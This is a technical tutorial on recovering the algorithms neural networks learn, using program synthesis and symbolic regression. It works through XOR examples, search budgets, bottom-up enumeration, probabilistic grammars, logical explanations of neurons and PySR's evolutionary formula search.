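# Recovering the algorithms neural networks learn with program synthesis and symbolic regression

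## What it means to recover an algorithm from a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. During training, an optimiser changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs on example inputs are close to the desired ones. After that the weights stay fixed, and the network maps each input to an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Anyone who has the weights can carry out this arithmetic, but it is much harder to see what procedure it amounts to, because the people who built the network chose how it would learn but did not design the procedure themselves.

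Recovering an algorithm from a network means finding a short program or formula that reproduces what the network computes. The target may be the whole network or a single component. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this field to reverse-engineering a compiled binary into readable source code. The comparison is a little too hopeful, because a trained network, unlike compiled software, never had source code, so a short program for it may not exist.

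The smallest useful example is a network that receives a sequence of bits, one at a time, and after each bit outputs 1 if that bit differs from the one before it and 0 if the two are the same. This operation is called exclusive or, XOR for short. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained such a network as one of 62 small tasks on which they tried to turn recurrent networks into Python code. Four rows describe everything it should do:

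| Previous bit | Current bit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

At the start of a sequence, the missing previous bit counts as 0.

### The parts of a network

The XOR network is a recurrent neural network, a kind that takes in a sequence one element at a time. Between elements it carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that holds whatever the network retains of the sequence so far. Two functions define it:

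$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

The state-update function $f$ combines the old hidden state with the new input $x_i$, and the output function $g$ turns the new hidden state into the output $y_i$. Since $x_i$ reaches $g$ only through the hidden state, that state has to contain both the answer for the current step and the bit needed for the next step's comparison. In the smallest network that Michaud and colleagues found for this task, a single number encodes both.

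Here $f$ and $g$ are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of network. A typical MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, passes each number through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds constants again: $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Present-day language models are mostly transformers, which have a different layout. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. From there on, each position in the text has a running vector, and these vectors together form the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

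$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output has gone in. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Because everything enters by addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the sum of what every component so far has contributed. That is convenient for anyone who wants to take out one component and put a program in its place, since the rest of the sum keeps its form.

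Attention is the work of several attention heads in parallel. A head computes, for each position, a set of weights over the positions in the text, which sum to 1:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The matrices $Q$ and $K$ hold a query vector and a key vector for each position, both computed from the residual stream, and $d$ is the length of each vector. A large entry $A_{ij}$ means that position $i$ takes much of its information from position $j$. The head mixes vectors from the source positions in proportion to the entries of $A$ and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that where the head gets information, which $A$ determines, is separable from what it copies and how it transforms it. A program can therefore target the attention matrix alone and leave the rest of the head unchanged. The MLP layers work on each position separately.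 Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis in 2021 because they had made much less progress on them.

### Program synthesis and symbolic regression

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes the classical form, in which the program must belong to a restricted language and satisfy a logical requirement. The language's grammar determines which operators, constants and variables a program may use and how they combine. In a variant called programming by example, the specification is a list of input-output pairs, such as the truth table for XOR. If the grammar allows AND, OR and NOT, one program that meets this specification is "(x and not y) or (y and not x)".

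Symbolic regression is the counterpart for numerical data. Ordinary regression fixes the form of a formula in advance, a straight line for instance, and fits the constants. Symbolic regression searches for the form and the constants together. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, a software package that applies the method to parts of neural networks, define the goal as

$$g = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}(y_i, g(x_i))$$

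where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of closed-form expressions and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error on each data point, often with a penalty for complexity. To measure complexity, they draw the formula as a tree, with operators at the branchings and variables or constants at the tips, and count the nodes.

XOR also has arithmetic formulas. Both $|x-y|$ and $x + y - 2xy$ match all four rows of the table, with four and nine nodes respectively. At $x = y = \tfrac12$, however, the first gives 0 and the second gives $\tfrac12$, so the table alone isn't enough to choose between them. A preference for short formulas would select $|x-y|$. But a network that accepts any real number as input also has definite outputs for inputs between those in the table, and the shorter formula isn't guaranteed to predict them better.

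On noisy data there is usually no exact formula, and greater accuracy requires a longer one. A search then produces a Pareto front, which Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, describes as a set of formulas where none can be made more accurate without adding complexity, or simpler without losing accuracy.

### Fitting the data, fitting the network, describing the steps

The definitions above don't specify where the values $y_i$ come from. If they are the correct answers to the task, the goal is to find a program that solves the task, and the network has little bearing on the result. Using the network's own outputs instead changes the goal to finding a program that behaves like the network, including its mistakes.

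Suppose that training had gone slightly wrong and the XOR network answered 1 for the row 1, 1. A search on its outputs should return OR. XOR would be the right answer to the task and the wrong description of this network. Fidelity is the name for agreement with the target, whether or not the target is right. For a program $p$, a target $t$ and a set of test inputs $D$ with discrete outputs, a natural measure is

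$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[\,p(x) = t(x)\,]$$

which is the share of inputs on which the two agree. XOR has a fidelity of 3/4 to the faulty network and OR has a fidelity of 1. For numerical outputs some measure of distance, such as the mean squared error, takes the place of the count. Exact recovery means agreement on every input in a stated domain, and the domain is part of the claim. XOR can be an exact recovery on pairs of bits and still be silent about an input of 0.3.

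Douven kept fitting the network separate from fitting the outcomes. He trained a small network to combine the forecasts of 15 language models on yes-or-no questions, then ran symbolic regression on the network's predictions instead of the actual outcomes, because he wanted to know how the network combined the forecasts. He used the outcomes only afterwards, to score the formulas as forecasters. Michaud and colleagues had less need for this distinction. They counted a task as solved when the program performed it perfectly, but they had also excluded every task that their networks failed to learn to 100% test accuracy, so a program that matched the task also matched the network, at least on the test data.

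The formula selected to describe a language model's arithmetic can differ from the textbook one. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit and count the ones in a string of bits, then fitted formulas to its answers. The textbook formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but their selection rule, which trades accuracy against length, picked a different formula each time. They take this to mean that the model is mostly right but makes some systematic errors. That is plausible, but extra terms can also come from quirks of the sample, and telling these explanations apart requires testing the formulas on new inputs.

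Even perfect fidelity doesn't establish how the network gets from input to output. For example, XOR can be computed as "(x and not y) or (y and not x)" or as "(x or y) and not (x and y)", which produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted 56 formulas for XOR within a modest depth limit. They then trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR and tried to establish which algorithm it used and where in the network it ran.

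They first started from the network and enumerated its circuits, which are sub-networks that connect inputs to outputs. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and the units in each could be consistently read as logic gates in 536 different ways on average. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might hold each algorithm's intermediate values. A place passed if changing the value there had the same effect on the output as changing it in the algorithm. They found 159 that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

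These are tiny networks, and training one on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but widening the hidden layers raised it from a median of 38 circuit readings at width two to 910,000 at width five. Méloux and colleagues allow for the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behavior and helps to control it, even if other explanations also fit. That seems right for inputs inside the tested domain. Outside it, two algorithms that agree on every tested input may give different answers, and then it matters which of them describes the network. Researchers have no agreed standard for deciding this, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that those in mechanistic interpretability do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

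### Why a program and not a sentence

Much interpretability work ends with an English description of a component, such as "this head looks at the previous noun". In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) object that such descriptions can be ambiguous and cannot be inserted into a network. They have a language model write programs for attention heads instead. A program has one meaning, and anyone can run it on new inputs and count how often its output differs from the target's. In a substitution test, the program replaces the component it describes, and the change in the network's behaviour shows how much the program missed.

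A recovered program can sometimes also be proved correct. Chaudhuri observes that formal verification works well only on programs that are small or that divide into separately checkable parts, and neural networks meet neither condition, but a recovered program may. One of the programs that Michaud and colleagues extracted adds two ten-bit numbers by carrying. A lookup table for the same job would need $2^{20}$ rows, more than a million, and would not show how the addition is done. They translated the program into Dafny, a language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it adds every pair of inputs correctly. The proof covers only the program, so whether the network agrees with the program on every pair is still a question of fidelity.

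A program can also be hard to read. For the AND of two bits, the same method returned a program with two internal variables, one of them defined by six clauses of four conditions each. This program is correct on every input, but the expression "c and d" would have been enough.

### The common pipeline

Methods in this area differ a great deal in their machinery but mostly follow the same four steps:

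1. Choose a target and record its inputs and outputs.
2. Put the records in a form that a search can handle.
3. Search for a program or formula.
4. Check the result and decide what to return.

For the XOR network, the records are the hidden state before each bit, the bit, the hidden state after it and the output. The hidden states are decimal numbers, but they form four clusters, which can represent two bits, $a$ and $b$. The records then become small tables of zeros and ones, and the search only has to find Boolean formulas that fit them. The program that Michaud and colleagues recovered starts with both variables at 0. For each new bit $c$, it sets $b$ to $a$ XOR $c$, then sets $a$ to $c$, and outputs $b$. On the sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, it gives 0, 1, 0, 1. There are only 1,024 sequences of ten bits, so a computer can check the program on all of them.

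With larger targets, information tends to be lost when the records are put into searchable form, and the search cannot recover it. The layers of a language model take in vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, far too many variables for symbolic regression. When Tan and colleagues replaced MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, they first compressed each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8. They found that this compression, more than the formulas fitted afterwards, limited how well the altered model predicted text. Hayes and colleagues kept only the strongest 2.5% of attention weights and wrote them out as text for the language model that proposes the programs.

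The search may enumerate candidates in order of size, evolve them by mutation and selection, or generate them with a language model. It runs within a budget, which limits the number of candidates, their size, the time or the money spent. Because the search can use up its budget without finding a program, the last step must decide what to return as well as check the candidates. A failed search shows only that no program was found within the budget, and the method must then return a fallback, such as the best approximate formula or the lookup table itself.

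## Searching a grammar of programs within a budget

The most direct way to find a program is enumerative search, which tries every expression the grammar allows, shortest first, until one matches the target or the budget runs out. It starts with expressions that have no operators, then tries those with one, then two, and so on. Each expression is run on a list of recorded inputs, and it matches if its output equals the target's recorded output on all of them. Because shorter expressions come first, a match is always as short as the grammar permits.

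### Counting the candidates

Suppose the target is XOR, recorded on the bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, so that a matching expression must output 0, 1, 1, 0. Let the grammar have three leaves, $x_1$, $x_2$ and the constant 1, and three operators, +, − and ×. (Constants such as 0.37 call for the numerical methods of symbolic regression.) An expression with $k$ operators is a tree with $k$ branchings and $k+1$ tips. The Catalan number $C_k$ gives the number of tree shapes. Each branching can hold any of the three operators and each tip any of the three leaves, so the number of expressions is

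$$N(k) = C_k \cdot 3^k \cdot 3^{k+1}, \qquad C_k = \frac{1}{k+1}\binom{2k}{k}$$

| Operators | Tree shapes | Expressions | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 27 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 486 | 516 |
| 3 | 5 | 10,935 | 11,451 |
| 4 | 14 | 275,562 | 287,013 |
| 5 | 42 | 7,440,174 | 7,727,187 |

None of the 516 expressions with up to two operators outputs 0, 1, 1, 0. Among the 10,935 with three operators, exactly two do: $(x_1-x_2)\times(x_1-x_2)$ and the same expression with the variables swapped. A computer can check all of these almost instantly. But each additional operator multiplies the number of expressions by a factor that approaches 36, and there are about $1.8\times10^{14}$ expressions with ten operators. Checking those alone would take more than five years at a million per second.

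Increasing the budget therefore has diminishing returns. In the bachelor's thesis *Combining the Smallest Subset of Programs from Enumerative Search with Decision Trees*, Molnár (2022) ran a plain enumerative solver on 100 string-editing problems. It solved 11 of them within 100 candidates, 19 within 1,000, 24 within 10,000 and 30 within 100,000.

How program length is measured also affects search time. Some early systems enumerated programs by the height of their syntax tree, the longest path from root to leaf, instead of by the number of nodes. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (Barke, Peleg and Polikarpova, 2020) compared the two orders on the task of deleting angle brackets from a string, with an operator that removes only one bracket at a time. The solution is a tall, thin tree of ten nodes. Enumeration by number of nodes found it in one second, while enumeration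 by height had not found it after 20 minutes.

### Building up and filling in

A search can build expressions in two directions. Top-down search starts from a single hole and repeatedly fills a hole with either a leaf or an operator whose arguments are new holes. On the way to XOR, it might pass through □, then □ × □, then (□ − □) × □, then ($x_1$ − □) × □. Finishing the expression takes seven such steps, and a computer can run it only after the last one.

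Bottom-up search stores the leaves in a bank and builds larger expressions by applying operators to expressions already in the bank. For example, it would store $x_1 - x_2$ when building expressions with one operator, then multiply it by itself to get $(x_1 - x_2) \times (x_1 - x_2)$ when building expressions with three. Every expression in the bank is a complete program, so the search can immediately run it on the recorded inputs and keep the results.

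An advantage of top-down search is that the code surrounding a hole is already known. Chaudhuri describes how such a search can split a task into subgoals and rule out choices that provably fail. In the XOR example, the product □ × □ must be 1 on the pairs 01 and 10, so whole-number factors must be both 1 or both −1 on each pair. This excludes most factors without running the complete expression. A bottom-up search builds pieces before it has a place for them, and most are useless, but it compensates by recognising duplicates. Ameen and Lelis (2023) point out in *Program Synthesis with Best-First Bottom-Up Search* that top-down search can use only weaker forms of this check, because most of the programs it generates are incomplete.

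### One expression per output vector

Many of the expressions in the table do the same thing. $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2 + x_1$ always agree, and on bits $x_1 \times x_1$ equals $x_1$. An expression's output vector is the list of its outputs on the recorded inputs, and two expressions are observationally equivalent if they have the same output vector. A bottom-up search keeps the first expression it generates for each vector, discards later ones, and builds larger expressions only from those it keeps.

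On the four bit pairs, the 27 expressions with one operator produce only 14 new output vectors. Of the nine products among them, only $x_1 \times x_2$ gives a new vector. To form expressions with two operators, the search combines the 14 new vectors with the three leaves, in either order and under any of the three operators. This makes 252 candidates instead of 486, and they yield 41 new vectors. At three operators, the search builds 1,326 candidates instead of 10,935. It therefore finds XOR within its first 1,608 candidates, whereas the full enumeration might need 11,451.

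Discarding an expression also removes the many larger expressions that would have contained it. In the angle-bracket task, Barke and colleagues found that the check cut the first round of combinations from 80 programs to 15. *HYSYNTH*, a synthesiser from 2024, relies on the same check, which its paper calls the key to the efficiency of bottom-up search.

Discarding duplicates loses no solution, because the output of $f(P_1, P_2)$ on the recorded inputs depends only on the outputs of $P_1$ and $P_2$ on those inputs. If a solution contains a discarded part, replacing that part with the equivalent one in the bank gives another solution of the same length or shorter. This reasoning applies only when every part has an output of its own. The body of a loop often has none until the surrounding program assigns values to its variables, and *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables*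 (2023) notes that conventional bottom-up search fails on such programs for this reason.

The equivalence also holds only on the recorded inputs, which matters more for a neural network than for a spreadsheet. The expression $x_1 + x_2 - (x_1+x_1)\times x_2$ has four operators and computes XOR on bits, so the search would discard it as a copy of $(x_1-x_2)\times(x_1-x_2)$. The two differ on inputs between 0 and 1, just as $x+y-2xy$ and $|x-y|$ do. If the network accepts such inputs, the discarded expression may describe it better. Recording the network's output on one of those inputs as well gives the two expressions different output vectors, so the search keeps both until one of them fails.

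### What to put in the grammar

Adding an operator to the grammar makes each level of the search larger. With a fourth binary operator such as division, the number of expressions is multiplied by $\tfrac43$ for each operator they contain, so there are 25,920 expressions with three operators instead of 10,935. If the target doesn't involve division, searching the additional expressions is wasted work.

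Adding an operator that fits the target can shorten the search, even though it makes the grammar larger. Suppose we add the absolute value, which takes one argument. The number of expressions with two operators rises from 486 to 570, but $|x_1 - x_2|$ is one of them. The search therefore needs at most 603 candidates and never reaches expressions with three operators.

Removing operators shrinks the search but can also eliminate every solution. Without +, only 3,240 expressions with three operators remain, and $(x_1-x_2)\times(x_1-x_2)$ is still among them. Removing − instead leaves the same number, but no expression of any size computes XOR. Sums and products of the three leaves never fall when an input rises from 0 to 1, whereas XOR falls from 1 to 0 when the pair 01 becomes 11. A search in this grammar could run forever without a match. Researchers have to choose the grammar before they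 know which case applies.

A small grammar also reduces accidental matches, because the more expressions a grammar contains, the more of them fit a given set of records by luck. For example, if the records lack the pair 11, $x_1 + x_2$ fits all three remaining rows with a single operator. The search stops there, and the result gives 2 on the missing row. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019) measured this effect in a tool that searches for logical conditions used in software verification. It compared pairs of successful runs on 180 problems, with the same problem but different grammars in each pair, and the richer grammar performed worse in 65% of cases. This was partly because the search space was larger, and partly because the tool more often chose an expression that fitted its examples but that a checker then rejected with a counterexample.

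A long program is a warning sign of the same problem. Barke and colleagues compared their own synthesiser, Probe, with CVC4, which had won the 2019 edition of the field's main competition. CVC4 solved more problems, but its programs were on average nine times as long. On the few problems that came with extra data, CVC4's programs were right on 68% of unseen inputs and Probe's on all of them. For one date-extraction task, CVC4 returned a program of size 73 where one of size 14 was enough. A reader would have learned little from the longer program even if it had been correct.

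Chaudhuri presents restricting the language as a way for people to build what they know about the likely solution into the search. When the target is a neural network, that knowledge is a guess about how the network works. For example, a grammar of Boolean operators makes every recovered program Boolean, whether or not the network's computation is Boolean.

### Trying likely programs first

Enumeration by size treats all operators alike. If something is known about which ones the solution will use, the search can try promising programs first and leave the grammar as it is. The usual device is a probabilistic grammar, which assigns a probability to each rule. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it, and the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum of costs:

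$$\text{cost}(P) = \sum_{r \in P} -\log p(r)$$

The search then tries programs in order of decreasing probability instead of increasing size. A program with probability $p$ is among the first $1/p$ candidates, because at most $1/p$ programs can have probability $p$ or higher.

Barke and colleagues tried this on a harder version of the angle-bracket task, whose solution has 19 nodes. When programs are ordered by size, the solution is somewhere in the first four million, and the search did not reach it in 20 minutes. With probabilities that favoured the string-replacement operator over concatenation, the solution was within the first 130,000 programs, and the search took five seconds. Those probabilities were chosen using knowledge of the solution, whereas Probe learns them during the search. When it finds a short program that satisfies some of the examples, it raises the probability of the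 rules in that program and restarts the search. Starting from equal probabilities, Probe found the same solution in 23 seconds. It solved 91 of 140 benchmark problems within ten minutes each, compared with 44 for the unguided version.

Drawing programs at random from the probabilistic grammar can take far more tries than enumerating them in order of probability. *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* (Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a grammar that applies a function $f$ to $x$ some number of times and stops after each application with probability one half. Assuming the solution is itself a random draw from the same distribution, enumeration finds it in two tries on average, while the expected number of random draws is infinite. A program with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ draws on average and is the solution with probability $p$, so each program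 contributes $p \times 1/p = 1$ to the expected number of draws, and there are infinitely many programs.

They also proved that the best distribution to sample from is proportional to the square root of the original one, when such a distribution exists. Sampling from it produces unlikely programs more often and, in the example, lowers the average to $(1+\sqrt2)^2 \approx 5.83$ tries. That is worse than enumeration, but a sampler needs almost no memory. An enumerator has to store what it has generated to produce the next program in the right order, and it can slow down as the store grows. *Eco Search* (Matricon, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2024) removed this slowdown with an algorithm whose work per program stays below a fixed bound however long it runs. With 300 seconds per task, the algorithm solved on average about 130 of 205 string problems, against 107 and 76 for two earlier algorithms that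 also enumerate in exact order of cost. Its store is still large, with a mean of 1.13 gigabytes per string problem.

Recent systems take the probabilities from a language model. *HYSYNTH* asks the model for a set of programs before the search begins and scores each grammar rule by how often those proposals use it. Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026), in *NARCISSUS*, object that this discards the information about where each rule belongs. Their synthesiser, Narcissus, keeps the proposals as trees. When it has to fill a hole, it looks at the rules on the path from the top of the candidate down to the hole and finds the proposals with the same path. If 8 proposals share the path and 6 of them continue with subtraction, subtraction gets a score of 0.75 for that hole. The full score is a weighted sum:

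$$H(r,p) = w_1 H_{\text{prefix}}(r,p) + w_2 H_{\text{reuse}}(r) + w_3 H_{\text{reg}}(r,p)$$

Here $p$ is the unfinished candidate and $r$ is the rule being scored. $H_{\text{prefix}}$ is the share just described, and $H_{\text{reuse}}$ is the share of proposals that contain the rule or fragment anywhere. $H_{\text{reg}}$ is higher for programs close in size to the proposals and includes a positive constant so that no rule scores zero.

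The constant matters most when the proposals are bad. On 587 problems about manipulating strings of bits, where the proposals solved only about 1%, Narcissus solved 350 within a million programs or 300 seconds, and unguided enumeration solved 302. Two searches guided by rule frequencies alone solved only 102 and 57, because they ranked rules missing from the proposals too low to try. On 100 visual puzzles with a grammar of 320 rules, Narcissus solved 40 and unguided enumeration solved 4. The advantage could be small when the proposals were good. On 70 string problems with proposals from GPT-4o, bottom-up search solved 49 with Narcissus's scores and 48 with rule frequencies.

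It is unclear how much of this carries over to the programs that neural networks learn. These benchmarks consist of tasks that people would write programs for, and the solutions to one widely used set of list-processing tasks have only one to five steps. A guide trained on such programs, or taken from a language model trained on human code, will favour the solutions a programmer would write, but a network may have learned something different. In that case the guide delays the search, and the most useful property of Hinnerichs and colleagues' method is that it can still reach the unexpected program.

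### What a search without a match proves

If a search tries every expression with up to two operators and none matches XOR, that proves no expression of that size in the grammar computes XOR. A search that stopped after 500 of the 516 candidates would not prove this, since any of the remaining 16 might match. The two outcomes can look alike in a results table, so a report of failure is informative only if it includes the size up to which the search was complete.

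If a search tries every expression within the budget and none matches the target on the recorded inputs, then none matches on any larger domain that contains those inputs, because a single disagreement rules an expression out. A match on the recorded inputs, by contrast, may still fail on a new input. The negative result holds only for the grammar searched. XOR has no expression with two operators in the grammar with +, − and ×, but it has one if the grammar also includes absolute value.

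The proof also depends on the enumerator generating every program it should. Fijalkow and colleagues published a theorem that their algorithm, Heap Search, enumerates every program exactly once. When Matricon and colleagues later checked the theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they found that the original pseudocode was incorrect for grammars with cycles, in which one kind of expression can contain another that can in turn contain the first. Such a bug can invalidate a claim that no program exists, but it doesn't undermine a program the search does find, because anyone can run that program to check that it works.

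Many practical searches deliberately give up completeness. Beam search keeps only a fixed number of the best-scoring candidates at each length and extends those. It can reach long programs with little compute, but it misses any solution whose early parts score badly. One of the two versions of Narcissus uses beam search, so a candidate that falls out of the beam is lost even though a constant keeps every rule available. Even a beam search that runs to its end doesn't show that no better program exists.

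### Logical formulas for single neurons

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) was an early application of this kind of search to real networks. Mu and Andreas mainly studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes. Each unit produces a map of activations over an image, which they turned into a yes-or-no mask by marking the pixels where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. They then searched for a logical formula over labelled concepts, such as "water" or "blue", that was true on the same pixels. The grammar joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The 1,105 concepts came from a dataset in which people had marked objects, parts, colours and scenes.

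Simple agreement would be a poor score here. A formula that is never true agrees with the unit on 99.5% of pixels. Mu and Andreas used intersection over union (IoU), which ignores the pixels where both are silent:

$$\text{IoU}(n, L) = \frac{\sum_x \mathbb{1}[M_n(x) \wedge L(x)]}{\sum_x \mathbb{1}[M_n(x) \vee L(x)]}$$

$M_n(x)$ is the unit's mask at pixel $x$, and $L(x)$ is the value of the formula there. The space of formulas was too large to enumerate, so they used beam search. At each step they extended the ten best formulas by one concept and kept the ten best results, until the formulas reached a maximum length.

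The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per formula to 0.099 with up to ten. Some rise was expected, because every short formula remains available when the limit goes up, but the longer formulas also corrected some misleading labels. The best single concept for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. At length ten, the formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields, excluded football fields, and scored 0.17. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated things.

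These scores are far from exact recovery. If a formula and a unit each cover the same number of pixels, an IoU of 0.099 means they share about 18% of them. Still, the formulas had some predictive value. One unit that contributed to the answer "swimming hole" had the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a picture blue, the network changed its answer to "grotto", and so did several other networks trained on the same data. In a second network, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, they found a unit that detected the word "nobody". Adding that word to a sentence made the network report a contradiction where there was none.

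When beam search returned poor formulas, it was unclear whether it had missed better ones. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) settled this for formulas of up to three concepts in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*. With 1,198 concepts and three connectives, there are about 15 billion such formulas, and they estimated that plain enumeration would take some 400 million hours. Their algorithm calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach. If this limit is below a score that another formula is certain to achieve, the algorithm drops the partial formula and all its extensions. It continues until nothing is left to extend. Since the limit is never too low, the remaining formula is the best in the whole space, although the algorithm expands less than 0.1% of that space. In the hardest setting, the search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly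 as long as the original beam search.

Beam search had returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. Some of these formulas differed only in wording, not in score. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room, so nothing supports this. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", with the same IoU. Beam search had joined "ball pit" and "flower" first and could not undo that step.

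The guarantee covers only formulas that add one concept at a time to the end of a chain, which excludes "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)". Within that space, better search helped only a little. For the units where the two methods disagreed, the mean IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18 and by even less in the other two networks. The low scores must come mostly from the limit on length, the list of concepts, or the units themselves, which may not respond to anything a short formula can describe. Mu and Andreas had already found a case where the list of concepts was the problem. One unit appeared to detect vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label, and the search returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

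## Fitting formulas to what a network computes

Most components of a neural network output decimal numbers, and a formula for such a component usually contains constants that nobody can list in advance. An enumerator can build some constants from smaller parts. With +, × and ÷ it can write 0.37 as 37/100 using only ones, but the obvious way takes 24 operators, far more than any search can reach. Cranmer (2023) explains in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* that operators, variables and integers give a finite set of expressions up to any given size, which brute force can in principle cover, but arbitrary real constants make the set uncountably infinite.

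Symbolic regression gets around this by leaving each constant blank. The expression $c_1 e^{c_2 x}$ stands for infinitely many functions, and a numerical optimiser looks for the values of $c_1$ and $c_2$ that best fit the data. The search then covers only the forms, which are again finite in number, and solves a small fitting problem for each one.

These fitting problems increase the compute needed for every candidate. A form also has no output vector until its blanks have values, so the duplicate check that made bottom-up search efficient no longer works without changes. Even when the form is correct, the optimiser may fail to find the right constants. If the data come from $\sin(20x)$ and the optimiser starts at $\sin(x)$, small changes to the constant hardly reduce the error, so the correct form can score as badly as a wrong one.

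### How PySR searches

PySR, Cranmer's open-source package, evolves formulas by mutation and selection. In the published settings, it starts with 40 populations of 1,000 random expressions, each with three nodes, such as $3.2 + x_1$. To make a new candidate, it draws 12 expressions from a population and copies the fittest with probability 0.9. Otherwise it moves on to the next fittest, and so on. It then mutates the copy at random, for example by rescaling a constant, swapping one operator for another, inserting a node, or replacing a branch with a single variable or constant. About one time in a hundred, PySR instead performs a crossover, in which two expressions selected the same way exchange branches. The new expression replaces the oldest one in the population, however fit that one is, so that copies of an early success cannot take over the population.

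PySR sometimes accepts changes that make a formula worse. If a mutation raises the error from $L$ to $L^*$, the chance of keeping it is roughly

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{L^*-L}{\alpha T}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed constant and the temperature $T$ falls from 1 to 0 during each round of evolution. Early in a round the populations spread out, and towards the end they settle on the best forms.

After a round of up to 300,000 mutations, PySR simplifies the expressions algebraically and fits their constants with BFGS, a standard optimiser that follows the slope of the error. Cranmer delays simplification until then because the search can reach some useful formulas only through redundant ones. For example, $x \cdot x - x \cdot x$ equals 0, but one mutation can turn it into $x \cdot x - x \cdot y$.

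Complexity is again the node count, unless the user sets other weights. A search that preferred short formulas would crowd out long ones, and long formulas can also crowd out short ones. To keep formulas of all lengths in the search, PySR multiplies a formula's error by a factor that grows with the number of recent candidates of the same complexity. Throughout the run, it records the most accurate formula found at each complexity and copies some of these back into the populations. PySR builds the Pareto front from this record.

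Like beam search, evolutionary search is not guaranteed to find the best formula of any length, and two runs on the same data can return different formulas.

### Choosing one formula from the front

To pick a single formula, PySR gives each entry $j$ on the front a score relative to the next simpler entry:

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\log(\text{loss}_j / \text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j - \text{complexity}_{j-1}}$$

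The formula with the largest proportional drop in error per added node scores highest. The choice can be close, as in an example from Tan and colleagues, who trained a network on particles that interact through an inverse-square force in two dimensions, then fitted formulas to one of the network's internal signals. Let $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ be the displacements between two particles, $r$ their distance and $m_2$ the mass of one of them. The correct form is $m_2(a\Delta x + b\Delta y)/r^3$, because the direction of the force contributes another factor of $1/r$. Here is the upper part of the front, with scores calculated from the published losses. The letter $c$ stands for a fitted constant, and every formula includes an added constant of about 0.08.

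| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $c/(r(r+\Delta x))$ | 0.0843 | 0.04 |
| 12 | $c\,\Delta x/r^3$ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | $c\,m_2\Delta x/r^3$ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | $c\,m_2(\Delta x+\Delta y)/r^3$ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | $c\,m_2(\Delta x+0.59\Delta y)/r^3$ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | $c\,(m_2+0.06)(\Delta x+0.59\Delta y)/r^3$ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The rule selects, by a narrow margin, the formula of complexity 18, which has the right form. If the true weight of $\Delta y$ had been 0.8 instead of 0.59, the last useful step would have gained less and the rule would probably have stopped at complexity 16.

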